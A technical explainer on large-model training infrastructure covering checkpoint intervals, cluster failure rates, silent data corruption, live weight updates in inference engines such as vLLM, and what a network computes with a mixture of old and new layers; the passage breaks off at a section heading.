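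All the processors must also save at the same training step. Clusters often warn a job shortly before stopping it, but the warning may reach only some of the machines. NVIDIA's software shares the warning among all processors at the end of the current step, so they all save then. The warning must leave enough time for one training step and the whole save. In NVIDIA's example, it comes 300 seconds before the time limit.

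### Saving while training continues

In synchronous saving, training waits until the checkpoint is on disk. Asynchronous saving copies the training state to other memory, resumes training, and writes the copy to disk in the background. The copying to memory has to finish before the next step changes the weights, or the checkpoint will contain values from two steps.

This can shorten the pause considerably. *FastPersist* (Wang, Ruwase and colleagues, 2024) combined background saving with faster, parallel disk writes. It created checkpoints up to 116 times faster than the baseline and could save after every step with negligible delay.

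The disadvantage of background saving is that the newest checkpoint may not be usable after a crash. NVIDIA's software removes the in-progress mark from a background save only when the next save begins or the run shuts down cleanly. Suppose a run saves every 1,000 steps and crashes at step 2,999. The files from step 2,000 may have been complete for a long time, but they are still marked as in progress, so the run resumes from step 1,000 and repeats 1,999 steps.

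### How often to save

Frequent saving takes time from training, and infrequent saving means repeating more work after a crash. Let T be the training time between saves, C the time each save takes from training, and M the mean time between failures. Saving costs a share C/T of the time. A failure comes halfway through an interval on average and destroys T/2 of work, and this happens about once every M. The total share lost is therefore

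C/T + T/(2M)

Setting the derivative, −C/T² + 1/(2M), to zero gives the best interval:

T ≈ √(2CM)

At this interval, saving checkpoints and redoing lost work take equal fractions of the run's time, which add up to √(2C/M). If a save takes 60 seconds and failures come every 3 hours, T is √(2 × 60 × 10,800) ≈ 1,138 seconds, or about 19 minutes. The run loses about 10.5% of its time, not counting restart time.

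Cutting the pause to 6 seconds, perhaps by saving asynchronously, reduces T to 6 minutes and the loss to 3.3%, provided the software publishes each checkpoint promptly. The interval does not have to be exact. With the original pause, saving half as often as the formula recommends raises the loss only from 10.5% to 13.2%.

The formula assumes that failures are random, that they come at a steady rate, and that C is small compared with M. *SPARe* (2026) credits it to Young (1974) and Daly (2006) and notes that it suits runs in which repeated work costs more than restarting. When restarts dominate, it recommends another formula, which Saxena and colleagues published in 2024:

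T = C + √(C² + 2C(M + R))

Here R is the restart time. In the example, with a ten-minute restart, this formula gives 20.5 minutes, which is close to the simpler formula's result. If failures come every 18 minutes, it gives 8.6 minutes, while the simpler formula gives 6.

Real failure rates also vary. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a cluster of 16,000 GPUs whose failure rate varied by a factor of seven. If the rate in the example rose sevenfold, the run would lose about 42% of its time if it kept saving every 19 minutes, but 28% if it saved every 7 minutes. It therefore makes sense to recalculate the interval from recent failures during a long run.

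### Failure rates in large runs

A mean time of three hours matches Meta's experience with Llama 3 in 2024. *Mycroft* (2025) reports 419 interruptions in 54 days of that training, or one every 3.1 hours, and *LLM-PRISM* (2026) gives the size of the cluster as 16,000 GPUs. Newer figures cover both smaller and larger systems:

| System | Processors | Time between failures | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
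| Cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) | 504 GPUs | 78 hours | 17 failures in 55 days |
| Llama 3 | 16,000 GPUs | 3.1 hours | 419 interruptions in 54 days |
| *Gemini 2.5* (2025) | Several groups of 8,960 TPUs | Under 30 minutes | "Multiple times per hour" |
| Estimate cited in *From Detection to Recovery* | 100,000 GPUs | About 30 minutes | Current GPU failure rates |
| *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) | About 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes | Assumption for a calculation |

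The failure rates in the first two rows are much closer when measured per GPU-hour. The small cluster had one failure per 39,000 GPU-hours and Llama 3 had one per 49,000. At those rates, a 100,000-GPU job would have a failure every 23 to 30 minutes. Network cables and connectors alone could cause failures that often. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each link lasted five years on average, a job of that size would probably have its first link failure within half an hour.

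With failures every 18 minutes and one-minute saves, the simple formula gives a loss of 33%, and restarts cost even more. The 100,000-GPU analysis assumes that the whole system stops for 10 of every 18 minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training. Its alternative divides the GPUs into 12 groups, each with a full copy of the model. After a failure, everything stops for 3 minutes, then 11 groups continue for 7 minutes while the twelfth recovers, and all 12 run for the remaining 8. Useful time rises to

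(8 + 7 × 11/12)/18 ≈ 80%

Google used a similar approach for Gemini 2.5. When some TPUs failed, training continued on the rest at about 97% of full speed. Each interruption lasted tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more when the run had to wait for replacement machines.

These systems rely less on checkpoints after routine failures because the surviving machines still hold the model. They need checkpoints after a power cut that stops every machine or an error that reaches every copy of the model.

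### Wrong values with a valid hash

A checkpoint with a matching hash can still contain wrong weights. In silent data corruption, faulty hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error. Training uses that result to update the weights, and the hash is valid because it is computed from the wrong weights. In data-parallel training, the copies on other machines are also corrupted, because the bad gradient enters the average that updates every copy.

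Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate from Google's data centres that about 1,000 chips per million cause silent corruption at some point in their lives. At that rate, a cluster of 16,000 chips would have about 16 such chips. When Google checked defective AI accelerators during real training jobs, the median defective chip produced a wrong output about once per 1,100 hours of checking. On one widely used server platform, tests before deployment caught only 12% of the defective machines that Google eventually found.

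Early testing misses many faults because they appear only under certain conditions. According to Meta (2025), they vary with the data, voltage, clock frequency, temperature and age of the chip, and a chip may start to fail only after months of use. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in testing before deployment, while 40% appeared after about a year of use. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs. Memory error counts, temperatures and clock speeds looked normal because the faults were in the arithmetic circuits, which memory protection does not cover.

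A corrupted run may look normal too. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained identical models on healthy machines and on 15 machines that had failed tests for silent corruption. In pre-training, the loss was nearly identical on healthy and faulty machines, but the weights gradually diverged. On one faulty machine, the weights showed no divergence for the first 450 steps, then diverged quickly.

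A defective machine can change a model's weights without making the model worse. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Mistral model on several question-answering tasks. Most models from defective machines scored about as well as those from healthy ones, and their answers differed no more than if the training data had come in another order. But on one task, the loss on one defective machine jumped near the end of the run, and the resulting model scored 0%, compared with 90.8% for the model from the healthy machine. Other machines had similar jumps earlier in the run, and further training repaired the damage. In these experiments a defective machine did all the training, so the effects were probably stronger than in a run with one bad machine among thousands.

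An error that barely changes the loss at first can do more lasting damage than one that makes it jump. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits while training two models with fewer than 140 million weights. Errors in many parts of the network caused large jumps in the loss that later faded. Errors in the queries and keys, which determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, barely moved the loss at first but left it furthest from normal at the end. The errors were artificial and the models small, but the results suggest that an alarm based on the loss could miss some of the most lasting damage.

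Repeating a suspicious step is a more direct test, since healthy hardware should give exactly the same result if the software is deterministic. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) tested models with up to 1.3 billion weights and limited the harm from injected errors by recomputing the latest step whenever an update looked abnormal. Google used a similar method at full scale when training Gemini 2.5 and repeated about 0.25% of steps. Of those repeats, 6% revealed real hardware corruption, or roughly one step in 6,700 overall. Google usually identified the faulty chip within minutes. In earlier large runs this could take many hours, and engineers then had to go back and repeat many steps. The true rate of corruption may be higher, because steps that looked normal did not trigger a repeat.

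### Keeping several generations

If corruption goes unnoticed for longer than the interval between saves, the latest checkpoint is already corrupted. Zheng and colleagues estimate that when a fault visibly affects the loss on only 0.01% of steps, engineers should expect to wait about 10,000 steps to notice it. By then the run has saved at least ten corrupted checkpoints. A developer who keeps only the last two has no clean checkpoint to return to and may have to restart training from the beginning.

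Software can cause the same delay. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance run on about a thousand GPUs that raised an alarm after more than 3,000 steps. Developers spent five days looking for the problem and didn't find it. The cause was a timing error in the code that occasionally corrupted a few values on one GPU. When the researchers compared the run with a correct one, the loss first differed at step 3,081, by only 0.00001.

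Keeping every checkpoint is the simplest protection, and it is the default in NVIDIA's software. This takes a lot of storage, since a checkpoint for a trillion-weight model is at least 6 TB if it includes Adam's averages. Users can instead keep only a set number of recent checkpoints, plus the one with the lowest validation loss. The lowest-loss checkpoint is not a reliable safeguard, because a corrupted model can have a normal loss.

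A scheme that needs less storage keeps checkpoints at increasing ages, for example roughly 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 intervals old. With a save every 19 minutes, eleven checkpoints spaced this way reach back about 13 days. Recovery repeats some extra training, because the nearest clean checkpoint may be up to twice as old as the fault. To find the clean checkpoints, engineers can rerun training from an older one on healthy machines and look for the first step where the results differ. This works only if training is deterministic. At ByteDance, making it deterministic changed the time per step by less than 0.01%.

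## Replacing the weights of a running model

The simplest way to deploy a new checkpoint is to restart the inference engine with the new files. The engine then has to reserve memory, load every weight and prepare its GPU code, and the model can't answer requests until it finishes. A company that updates a product every few months can accept that delay. In reinforcement learning, however, new weights arrive after each training step, usually every few minutes to tens of minutes according to *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Developers therefore replace the weights while the engine keeps running. Even so, *WeightBridge* reports that GPUs in one production workload spent up to 27% of the time stalled on weight transfers.

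A running engine also limits where the new weights can go. To save time, it records a sequence of GPU operations once, as a CUDA graph, and replays the graph for each new token. The graph refers to fixed memory addresses, so replaying it would not use new weights stored anywhere else. vLLM's *What is Layerwise (Re)loading?* describes a procedure that keeps the graph valid by copying new weights into the old addresses.

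### One tensor's route into the engine

Take an attention layer whose query matrix has 4,096 rows and whose key and value matrices have 1,024 rows each. The rows come in groups of 128, called heads, so there are 32 query heads, 8 key heads and 8 value heads. Suppose eight GPUs share the layer. The seven operations that Hao and colleagues list, mentioned earlier, then work like this:

1. Fuse: the engine joins the three matrices into one with 6,144 rows, so that the GPU can do one multiplication instead of three.
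2. Rearrange: it transposes or reshapes the weights if the file format differs from its own. Llama 4's expert weights need this, for example.
3. Select: it picks out the parts this GPU will use. This matters mostly for experts, since a GPU may run only a few of them.
4. Shard: it takes this GPU's eighth of each matrix, which is 512 query rows, 128 key rows and 128 value rows.
5. Buffer: it copies those 768 rows to a temporary area reserved for the layer.
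6. Process: it converts the number format if necessary and adds any padding or reordering that the GPU code expects.
7. Copy: it writes the result over the old weights.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. Cutting the fused matrix into eight equal slices would give the first GPU 768 query rows and no keys or values. With 16 GPUs, there are fewer key heads than GPUs, so each pair of GPUs needs the same key and value rows but different query rows.

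Hao and colleagues' direct transfers carry out the first four steps on the training machines, which avoids sending rows that the receiver would discard. The trainer therefore needs exact information about which rows each GPU keeps. To provide it, the engine passes a dummy tensor, which has a shape but no data, through its own loading code at start-up and records each operation. The trainer later repeats these operations on the real weights. A loader that depends on actual values can't process the dummy tensor, but it fails at start-up, before it can damage anything.

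vLLM processes a layer as soon as all its weights have arrived, then copies it over the old one. An update that stops halfway can therefore leave some layers new and others old, and the next section covers what such a model computes. The order of arrival matters too, because the engine has to keep a buffer for every layer that is still incomplete. One full expert layer of Kimi K2 takes about 30 GB in BF16, so careless buffering can exhaust a GPU's memory in the middle of an update. For reinforcement learning, vLLM now recommends another mode, direct reload, over the layer-by-layer default.

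### The four phases and what happens when one fails

The start, update and finish commands described earlier are three of the four phases in vLLM's protocol. The remaining phase, initialize, opens the connection between the trainer and the engine once per training run, according to *Native RL APIs in vLLM* by Hao, Hegde and colleagues.

A failed update call leaves the model mid-reload while the server's health check still reports success. A load balancer that relies on this check will keep sending requests to the server. If the trainer sends a model in six batches and the fourth call fails, the trainer must go back to the start command and resend all six batches, not just the last three. vLLM's documentation links this warning to issue 57854 in the project's public tracker.

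The version number isn't a reliable warning either. The engine records a new version when an update finishes, so after a failed update it will probably still report the old one, even though its memory may no longer hold the old model. The software that controls the update is best placed to act because it receives the error. It should take the engine out of service after any failed call and put it back only after a complete update.

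Engines also have to stop generating before new weights start arriving, and for a time pausing them caused deadlocks. Some large models run on several groups of GPUs that must all take part whenever any group is computing a token. Suppose group A receives a request and begins computing just as a pause command arrives. The command takes effect at group B first, so B never joins the computation. The trainer then begins its transfer, which also needs every group. B joins the transfer and waits there for A, which is still waiting for B to join the computation, so neither can proceed.

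Hao, Hegde and colleagues fixed this by pausing in two stages. Each group first stops taking new work but still joins any computation that another group has begun. Every 32 steps, the groups check whether they have all reached this state. If so, they stop together, and only then does the trainer send weights. Another team, Prime-RL, then ran more than 100 training steps on GLM-5.1, with 16 machines training and 16 generating, and its updates went through normally.

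### A reload that produced gibberish

A deadlock is obvious, but an update can also finish without a crash and leave the model writing nonsense. *Fix silent MoE corruption in the legacy multi-chunk weight sync* (jamesbraza, 2026), a pull request (a proposed code change with a public discussion attached), describes such updates in SkyRL, an open-source framework for reinforcement learning. It covers two separate faults, both in mixture-of-experts models.

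The first concerned the order of two blocks of weights. Many experts have a gate matrix W₁ and a second matrix W₃, and multiply their results:

s(W₁x) × (W₃x), with s(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The engine keeps W₁ and W₃ in a single tensor. Since version 0.20, vLLM has swapped the two halves after loading when it uses certain GPU code that expects W₃ first. SkyRL's older update path wrote new weights into the tensor in the original order and did not repeat the swap, so the GPU used each matrix in place of the other. If W₁x is 2 and W₃x is −1 for some entry, the correct result is −1.76, but swapping the matrices gives −0.54. Similar errors throughout the model turned the output into fragments of words from several languages.

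Every weight had arrived with the right value, and the tensor had the right shape. A checksum of the data the engine received would have matched.

An earlier change to SkyRL handled the swap by calling vLLM's full reload routine, which repeats the processing. But SkyRL sends large models in chunks, and it started, loaded and finalized a separate reload for each chunk. When vLLM finalizes a reload, it restores any layer that received no weights to what it held before the call. jamesbraza traces the remaining corruption to this. The engine logged a "Failed to load weights" warning for each layer missing from each chunk, but it continued.

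The proposed fix starts one reload before the first chunk and finalizes it after the last, as in the four-phase protocol. Its test sends a model in several chunks and checks that no such warning appears. An automated reviewer pointed out that an update abandoned between start and finish might leave a worker unusable, much like the failure described in vLLM's documentation. jamesbraza reported addressing the reviewer's comments.

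A SkyRL maintainer agreed with the approach but asked what conditions would produce garbled text, since a GLM 4.7 run that certainly used more than one chunk seemed to work with only the earlier change. jamesbraza replied that the damage grows with the number of chunks, and that this run used few because training and generation shared the same GPUs. According to jamesbraza, the model was still being corrupted and the errors would build up over many updates. The reply also linked the question to evidence of corruption in GLM 4.7 posted elsewhere.

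The maintainer's question was a good one, because restoring absent layers doesn't obviously explain the gibberish. If finalizing returns a layer to its state just before the call, a layer that an earlier chunk had updated should keep its new weights. A layer whose weights are split between two chunks seems more vulnerable, because neither call has the whole layer. More chunks would split more layers, which would fit the claim that the damage grows with the number of chunks.

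The successful run is weak evidence to the contrary, because in reinforcement learning the trainer keeps its own correct copy of the weights, and training can continue on text from a slightly damaged engine. To settle the question, someone would have to compare the engine's outputs with those of one that had loaded the same weights from scratch.

### Mismatched layouts and formats

The swapped blocks are one example of a general problem. Training software arranges weights for large batches and high throughput, while inference software arranges them to produce one token quickly. An update therefore has to convert the weights from one layout to the other, and incorrectly converted weights may still fit the destination.

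Developers have tried several ways to translate the weights correctly. Awex, a transfer tool from Ant Group, uses a table of rules written by hand for each model and each pair of programs. *WeightBridge* points out that Awex cannot handle a model missing from the table, and fails silently when a new version of the engine loads a model differently. Prime-RL records the operations that convert trainer weights into engine weights, much as Hao and colleagues do with their dummy tensor. This method adapts to changes in the engine, but it works only if every conversion uses operations from PyTorch, the library most of this software runs on.

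An update can also corrupt weights stored in smaller number formats if it replaces the stored values but not their scale. In a common version of FP8, each block of 128 × 128 weights shares one scale, and each weight is its stored value times that scale. If the stored value is 96 and the correct scale is 0.001, the weight is 0.096. An update that replaced the values but left an old scale of 0.002 would double every weight in the block. *When Shards Fly* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ShardFly that sends each block's scale and values together in one record, which is about half the size of the same block in BF16. The receiver still writes the scales and values to separate tensors, so an interruption between the two writes could leave one updated without the other.

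vLLM has removed one source of disagreement from its protocol. The trainer sends settings such as buffer sizes during initialization and the engine adopts them, so operators never enter them twice. vLLM also has a test tool, on a development branch, that pushes a checkpoint into a running server without any trainer. It compares the model's outputs on fixed tokens before and after the update, along with its accuracy on school mathematics problems. If the checkpoint is the one the server started with, the outputs should stay the same, and swapped blocks would show up immediately.

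### Overwriting in place or staging a second copy

All the updates above overwrite the live weights, so an update that fails partway has already destroyed part of the old version. A staged update assembles the new weights in separate memory and switches to them when they are complete. A third approach overwrites the weights in place but keeps a complete version on another machine.

| Method | Extra memory | Pause in generation | After a failure partway |
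|---|---|---|---|
| In place | Small buffers | The whole transfer | Part of the old version is gone, so the trainer must resend everything |
| Staged | Up to a full second copy | Only the switch | The old version still works, and the engine can discard the new one |
| In place, with versions elsewhere | Small buffers, plus an occasional copy in ordinary memory | The whole transfer | The engine fetches a complete version from another machine |

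Staging takes a lot of memory. Xiao and colleagues mostly tested a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights, which takes 61 GB in BF16. If four GPUs share it, a second copy needs about 15 GB on each. That would leave less memory for the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so the engine could serve fewer conversations at once.

In-place updates need much less extra memory. ShardFly replaced the whole model in 0.335 seconds with 0.91 GiB of extra memory per GPU. Network transfer alone would have taken about 0.305 seconds, so the update could not have been much faster. In the same test, WeightBridge was the fastest existing system, at 0.473 seconds with 4.54 GiB. When Xiao and colleagues shrank its buffers, its memory use fell to 1.89 GiB but the update took 2.08 seconds. They measured the systems in separate sessions and designed one of them, so the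 exact ratios deserve some caution.

During an in-place update, every engine waits until the slowest has finished. Xiao and colleagues measured these pauses in complete training runs with 16 GPUs generating text. Each update took about 7 seconds with a common broadcast method and 1.0 to 1.3 seconds with ShardFly. ShardFly cut the GPU time lost to each pause from around 110 GPU-seconds to between 13 and 19, but the whole run produced only 5.5% to 6.7% more text because most of its time went into generation and training.

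A fast in-place update weakens the case for staging because it shortens both the wait and the time in which something can break, but it doesn't change the consequences of a failure. If an engine that only produces training text loses the old version, the weights have to be sent again. Keeping a working copy until the new one is ready matters more when the engine serves users or controls a machine.

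Staging also has a drawback in training, because the engine keeps generating text with the old weights while the new ones arrive in the background. *WeightBridge* notes that classic reinforcement-learning algorithms are designed for text from the current version of the model, and that the methods for correcting the difference need extra tuning. It therefore supports both modes.

### Keeping versions on other machines

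TensorHub, which ByteDance uses in production, takes the third approach. A large run usually has many identical copies of the model, so Ye and colleagues avoid storing another one. A central server keeps only a list of which machines hold which version. When a machine needs version 12, the server directs it to a machine that already has that version, and the data travels straight from one GPU's memory to the other's. The receiver can then supply version 12 to other machines.

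TensorHub relies on two rules. The first, which Ye and colleagues call the mutability contract, sets out when a machine may reuse its weight memory for a new version. A machine must not overwrite weights while another is reading them, or the reader would end up with parts of two versions. The second rule, the retention protocol, defines which versions must stay available. If the last GPU copy of such a version is about to disappear, TensorHub first saves a copy in ordinary CPU memory.

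A machine that crashes can therefore restart and fetch a complete version from any surviving machine, without interrupting the trainer. In a run on 1,024 GPUs, TensorHub also cut total GPU waiting time by a factor of up to 6.7 compared with NCCL, NVIDIA's standard communication library. But it keeps only the few most recent versions, on the assumption that nobody needs older ones in reinforcement learning, so a developer who discovers a fault days later still needs checkpoints on disk.

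### Engines that die and rejoin

Hao and colleagues reported in August 2026 that a Kimi K2 weight transfer took 7.53 seconds on 48 machines with eight GPUs each. Thirty-two machines held the training copy and 16 held four inference copies, so the update moved 7.9 TB. They estimated that the network could have delivered the weights in 1.25 seconds. However, because of vLLM's layer buffers, receiving from all parts of the trainer at once could have exhausted the GPUs' memory. The parts sent their weights in turn instead, which raised the minimum transfer time to about 5 seconds.

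The failure test described earlier was a separate, much smaller run. It trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model on four machines to write database queries. When an engine failed, a router sent its requests to the other three, and the trainer contacted only working engines until the failed one rejoined. Training converged as usual.

However, a dead engine is the easier case. It loses all its weights and cannot serve requests until it has loaded a complete set. An engine that survives a failed update is more dangerous because it can still generate text. Killing engines at chosen training steps does not test that case. The researchers would have had to cut the connection partway through a transfer and check what the surviving engine did.

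### Sending only the weights that changed

Even the fastest of these methods would be slow over ordinary internet connections. In one training run spread over several sites, sending a 32-billion-weight model took an average of 14 minutes. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that most of that data does not need to be sent. They trained five models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, by reinforcement learning and compared the BF16 weights before and after each step. About 99% had not changed, and the figure stayed above 98% even in the worst steps.

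Rounding causes this, as *RL's Razor* also observed. The trainer keeps its weights in 32 bits, and nearly all of them move a little at every step. The engine uses 16-bit copies, which change only when the 32-bit value has moved far enough to round differently. That distance is roughly 1/256 of the weight, or about 0.00004 for a typical weight of 0.01. One Adam step at the learning rate in these experiments moves the weight by about 0.000003, so the engine's copy changes only after around 13 steps in the same direction. A higher learning rate would change more weights per step, so the saving depends on training with small steps.

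Miahi and Belilovsky's system, PULSESync, sends a patch that lists the positions and new values of the changed weights. It sends new values rather than differences because repeatedly adding differences would build up rounding errors. In tests over the public internet, patches for a 7-billion-weight model averaged 108 MB, compared with 14 GB for the whole model.

The weakness of patches is that each one works correctly only if the previous one was applied. Suppose patch 5 changes weight A from 0.50 to 0.51 and patch 6 changes weight B. An engine that misses patch 5 but applies patch 6 has the old A and the new B. Later patches will not include A until it changes again, which may take many steps. If the engine received full updates instead, the next one would correct A.

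PULSESync guards against this with a hash. The trainer hashes the full weights that the engine should have after the patch, and the engine hashes its own weights and compares the two. If a patch is missing or damaged, the hashes differ, and the engine discards its weights and starts again from a full checkpoint, which the trainer publishes every 50 steps. The trainer also uploads a marker after each patch or checkpoint is complete, and engines ignore anything without a marker. If a patch fails to upload, the trainer sends a full checkpoint instead.

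Recovery is much slower than a normal update. Miahi and Belilovsky give these times for a 7-billion-weight model on a 400-megabit connection:

| Operation | Next patch only | Recovery with nine patches |
|---|---|---|
| Download full checkpoint | – | 280 s |
| Download patches | 2.2 s | 19.8 s |
| Decompress | 0.6 s | 5.4 s |
| Apply | 0.3 s | 2.7 s |
| Check hashes | 0.8 s | 7.2 s |
| Total | 3.9 s | 315.1 s |

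Every patch time in the last column is exactly nine times the one beside it, which suggests that the researchers calculated the recovery time from single-patch measurements. By the same calculation, an engine that needed 49 patches would take almost eight minutes to recover, though downloading one patch while applying another would shorten that.

The published procedure also uses the slow path, loading a full checkpoint, more often than necessary. An engine one step behind applies the next patch, but an engine two steps behind loads a full checkpoint, even though both missing patches are normally still available. Engines also apply patches in place, so they overwrite the old values before the hash check can detect a bad patch. An engine could save those values first, using no more space than the changed weights take up, and restore them if the hash did not match.

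Every transfer in the internet tests passed its hash check, which is good evidence that the patches reproduce the trainer's weights exactly. But this also means the tests never triggered recovery from a failed check. The hash covers only the BF16 weights as the trainer defines them, and an engine may still fuse, reorder or convert those weights afterwards. A mistake at that stage, like SkyRL's swapped blocks, would break the model without failing the hash check.

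## What a model computes with a mixture of old and new weights

When an update stops halfway, the resulting mixture of old and new layers may fail even if both versions work well, because the versions can arrange the same information differently in the numbers that pass from one layer to the next.

### A bad mixture of two good networks

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its first layer produces two hidden values, h₁ and h₂, and its second layer turns them into an output. The old version computes

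h = (x₁, x₂), output = 2h₁ + 3h₂

The new version stores the inputs in the opposite order, and its second layer has weights to match:

h = (x₂, x₁), output = 3h₁ + 2h₂

For the input (1, 10), the old version gives 2 × 1 + 3 × 10 = 32 and the new one gives 3 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 32. The two versions agree on every other input too. If an update stops after replacing the first layer, the hidden values become (10, 1), and the old second layer computes 2 × 10 + 3 × 1 = 23. An old first layer with a new second layer also gives 23.

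The error equals x₁ − x₂, so it is zero when the inputs are equal. For (5, 5), both versions and both mixtures give 25, so a quick test with that input would pass. SkyRL's swapped expert matrices, described in the previous section, were the same kind of fault.

The damage depends on how far apart the versions are. Suppose the update adds D₁ to the first weight matrix, W₁, and D₂ to the second, W₂. Without non-linear functions, the new output is

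(W₂ + D₂)(W₁ + D₁)x = W₂W₁x + W₂D₁x + D₂W₁x + D₂D₁x

In the example, the four terms are 32, −9, −9 and +18. Each layer's change is harmful alone, and the last term, which appears only when both layers change, cancels the harm. If both changes were a hundredth as large, the terms would be 32, −0.09, −0.09 and 0.0018. The new version would give 31.82 and a mixture would give 31.91, about halfway between the old and new versions. A mixture of very similar versions should therefore behave much like either of them. Its output can fall slightly outside the range between theirs if the changes in two layers offset each other.

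### Reordered units

Reordering a layer's units without changing the network's output is possible in networks of any size, and researchers call this permutation symmetry. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, write a layer as

z_next = σ(Wz + b)

where z is the list of values coming in, b holds the biases and σ is a non-linear function applied to each entry. Let P be a matrix that reorders a list. Replacing W with PW and b with Pb reorders the layer's outputs, and multiplying the next layer's weights by Pᵀ undoes the reordering. The network as a whole computes exactly what it did before. If an update installed only one of the two changes, the next layer would multiply the right numbers by the wrong weights.

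The units in a layer of 512 can be ordered in 512! ways. Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent arrangements for a small network with three such layers. Chance determines which arrangement a training run reaches, so two separate runs will practically never reach the same one. Equal test scores therefore do not indicate whether two models could exchange layers.

### Averages of two models

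Most of the evidence on combining models concerns averages. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, copied an image classifier at some point in its training, finished training the two copies on the same data in different random orders, and tested 30 weighted averages of the results. They measured the error barrier:

barrier = max E(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − ½[E(θ₁) + E(θ₂)]

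E is the error rate, θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights, and the maximum is over all values of α from 0 to 1. If the barrier is close to zero, the models are linearly mode connected. Frankle and colleagues counted a barrier under two percentage points as close to zero.

When the copies were made before any training, the worst averages did no better than random guessing for every network except the smallest. Besides their starting weights, the copies had to share the early part of training, which was 1.5% of the run for VGG-16, 3% for ResNet-20, 16% for Inception-v3 and 20% for ResNet-50.

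Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model do not always average well either. The two classifiers that Schumann and colleagues could not average, described earlier, had the same starting point, but fine-tuning had moved their weights too far apart.

Ainsworth and colleagues tried to connect image classifiers that had been trained entirely separately. They reordered the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible, then averaged the two networks' weights. The barrier disappeared for handwritten digits and for very wide networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. On ImageNet, a much larger set, it fell by 67%. The order of the units therefore explains much of the incompatibility between separately trained models, but perhaps not all of it, because narrow networks still had a barrier after reordering.

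A half-finished update can raise the loss even when averaging the old and new weights does not. Averaging moves every weight the same fraction of the way to its new value, whereas an interrupted update moves some weights all the way and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose the loss is (*a* − *b*)², the old weights are *a* = *b* = 0 and the new ones are *a* = *b* = 1. Every average has a loss of 0, but replacing only *a* gives a loss of 1.

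In the network with reordered inputs, averaging the old and new weights in both layers gives hidden values of (5.5, 5.5) and an output of 27.5, the mean of 32, 32, 23 and 23. The average combines both matching pairs of layers with both mismatched pairs, but a half-finished update has only a mismatched pair. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that making models wide enough can connect them without any reordering. The merged model's output matches the combined output of the two originals, but this result depends on having both sets of weights in every layer, which a half-finished update lacks.

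### Separately trained language models

Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, have more symmetries than simple classifiers. Attention, for example, depends on the product of a query matrix and a key matrix. If those were single numbers, one model could have a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3, while another had 6 and 1, and both products would be 6. Combining the query weight from one model with the key weight from the other gives 2 or 18. Rotating the list of values that passes from layer to layer also leaves the model's output unchanged, if every layer's weights rotate with it.

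*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) trained two small GPT-2-style models from scratch and averaged their weights. Without alignment, the loss barrier was 4.35, which multiplies perplexity by about 77 if the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual. Learning the best reordering cut the barrier to 1.58. Allowing rotations as well cut it to 0.41, which still multiplies perplexity by 1.5. The same method removed the barrier for image transformers.

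In mixture-of-experts models, the order of the experts is arbitrary too. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports that reordering alone was enough to connect separately trained models of this type. The router in these models assigns tokens to experts. If an update replaced the router but not the experts, and the two versions ordered their experts differently, every token could go to the wrong expert.

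These tests used small models. Theus and colleagues tested six-layer models, and the largest in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) was a 12-layer GPT-2. Larger models can arrange the same information in more ways, so there is little reason to expect their weights to mix better without alignment.

### Resetting single layers

In older experiments, Zhang, Bengio and Singer replaced whole layers instead of averaging them. For *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019), they trained image classifiers, reset one layer to its values from before training or from an early checkpoint, and tested the network without retraining it. In a separate test, they filled the layer with new random numbers.

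Replacing the weights in any layer with new random values reduced the accuracy of a plain network trained on handwritten digits to chance. Resetting the first layer to its values from before training also did severe damage, but resetting later layers this way had hardly any effect. How far a layer's weights had moved during training did not clearly predict how much damage the reset would do.

Residual networks were more tolerant. Each of their blocks adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, so information can bypass a bad block. The table gives error rates in per cent, averaged over the blocks that Zhang and colleagues reset one at a time.

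| Network | CIFAR-10, intact | CIFAR-10, one block reset | ImageNet, intact | ImageNet, one block reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 34.7 | 38.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 8.5 | 8.9 | 32.8 | 33.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 31.7 | 32.4 |

These averages leave out the first block of each stage, where the data change shape. They also don't show the effect of resetting several blocks at once. Layers that were harmless to reset individually were mostly not harmless to reset together. Zhang and colleagues could reset up to about half without harm if they chose them carefully, for example every other block, but an interrupted update is more likely to leave an unbroken run of old layers.

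A layer's more recent weights do not always fit the rest of the network better than its older ones. For many layers in some networks, restoring the values from after the first pass through the data did more damage than restoring the untrained values.

These experiments are harsher than a real update in one respect, because resetting a layer to its untrained state erases everything the layer learned. An old layer from a working model would usually be much closer to the new layer. Zhang and colleagues also tested only image classifiers.

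### Swapping layers between fine-tuned language models

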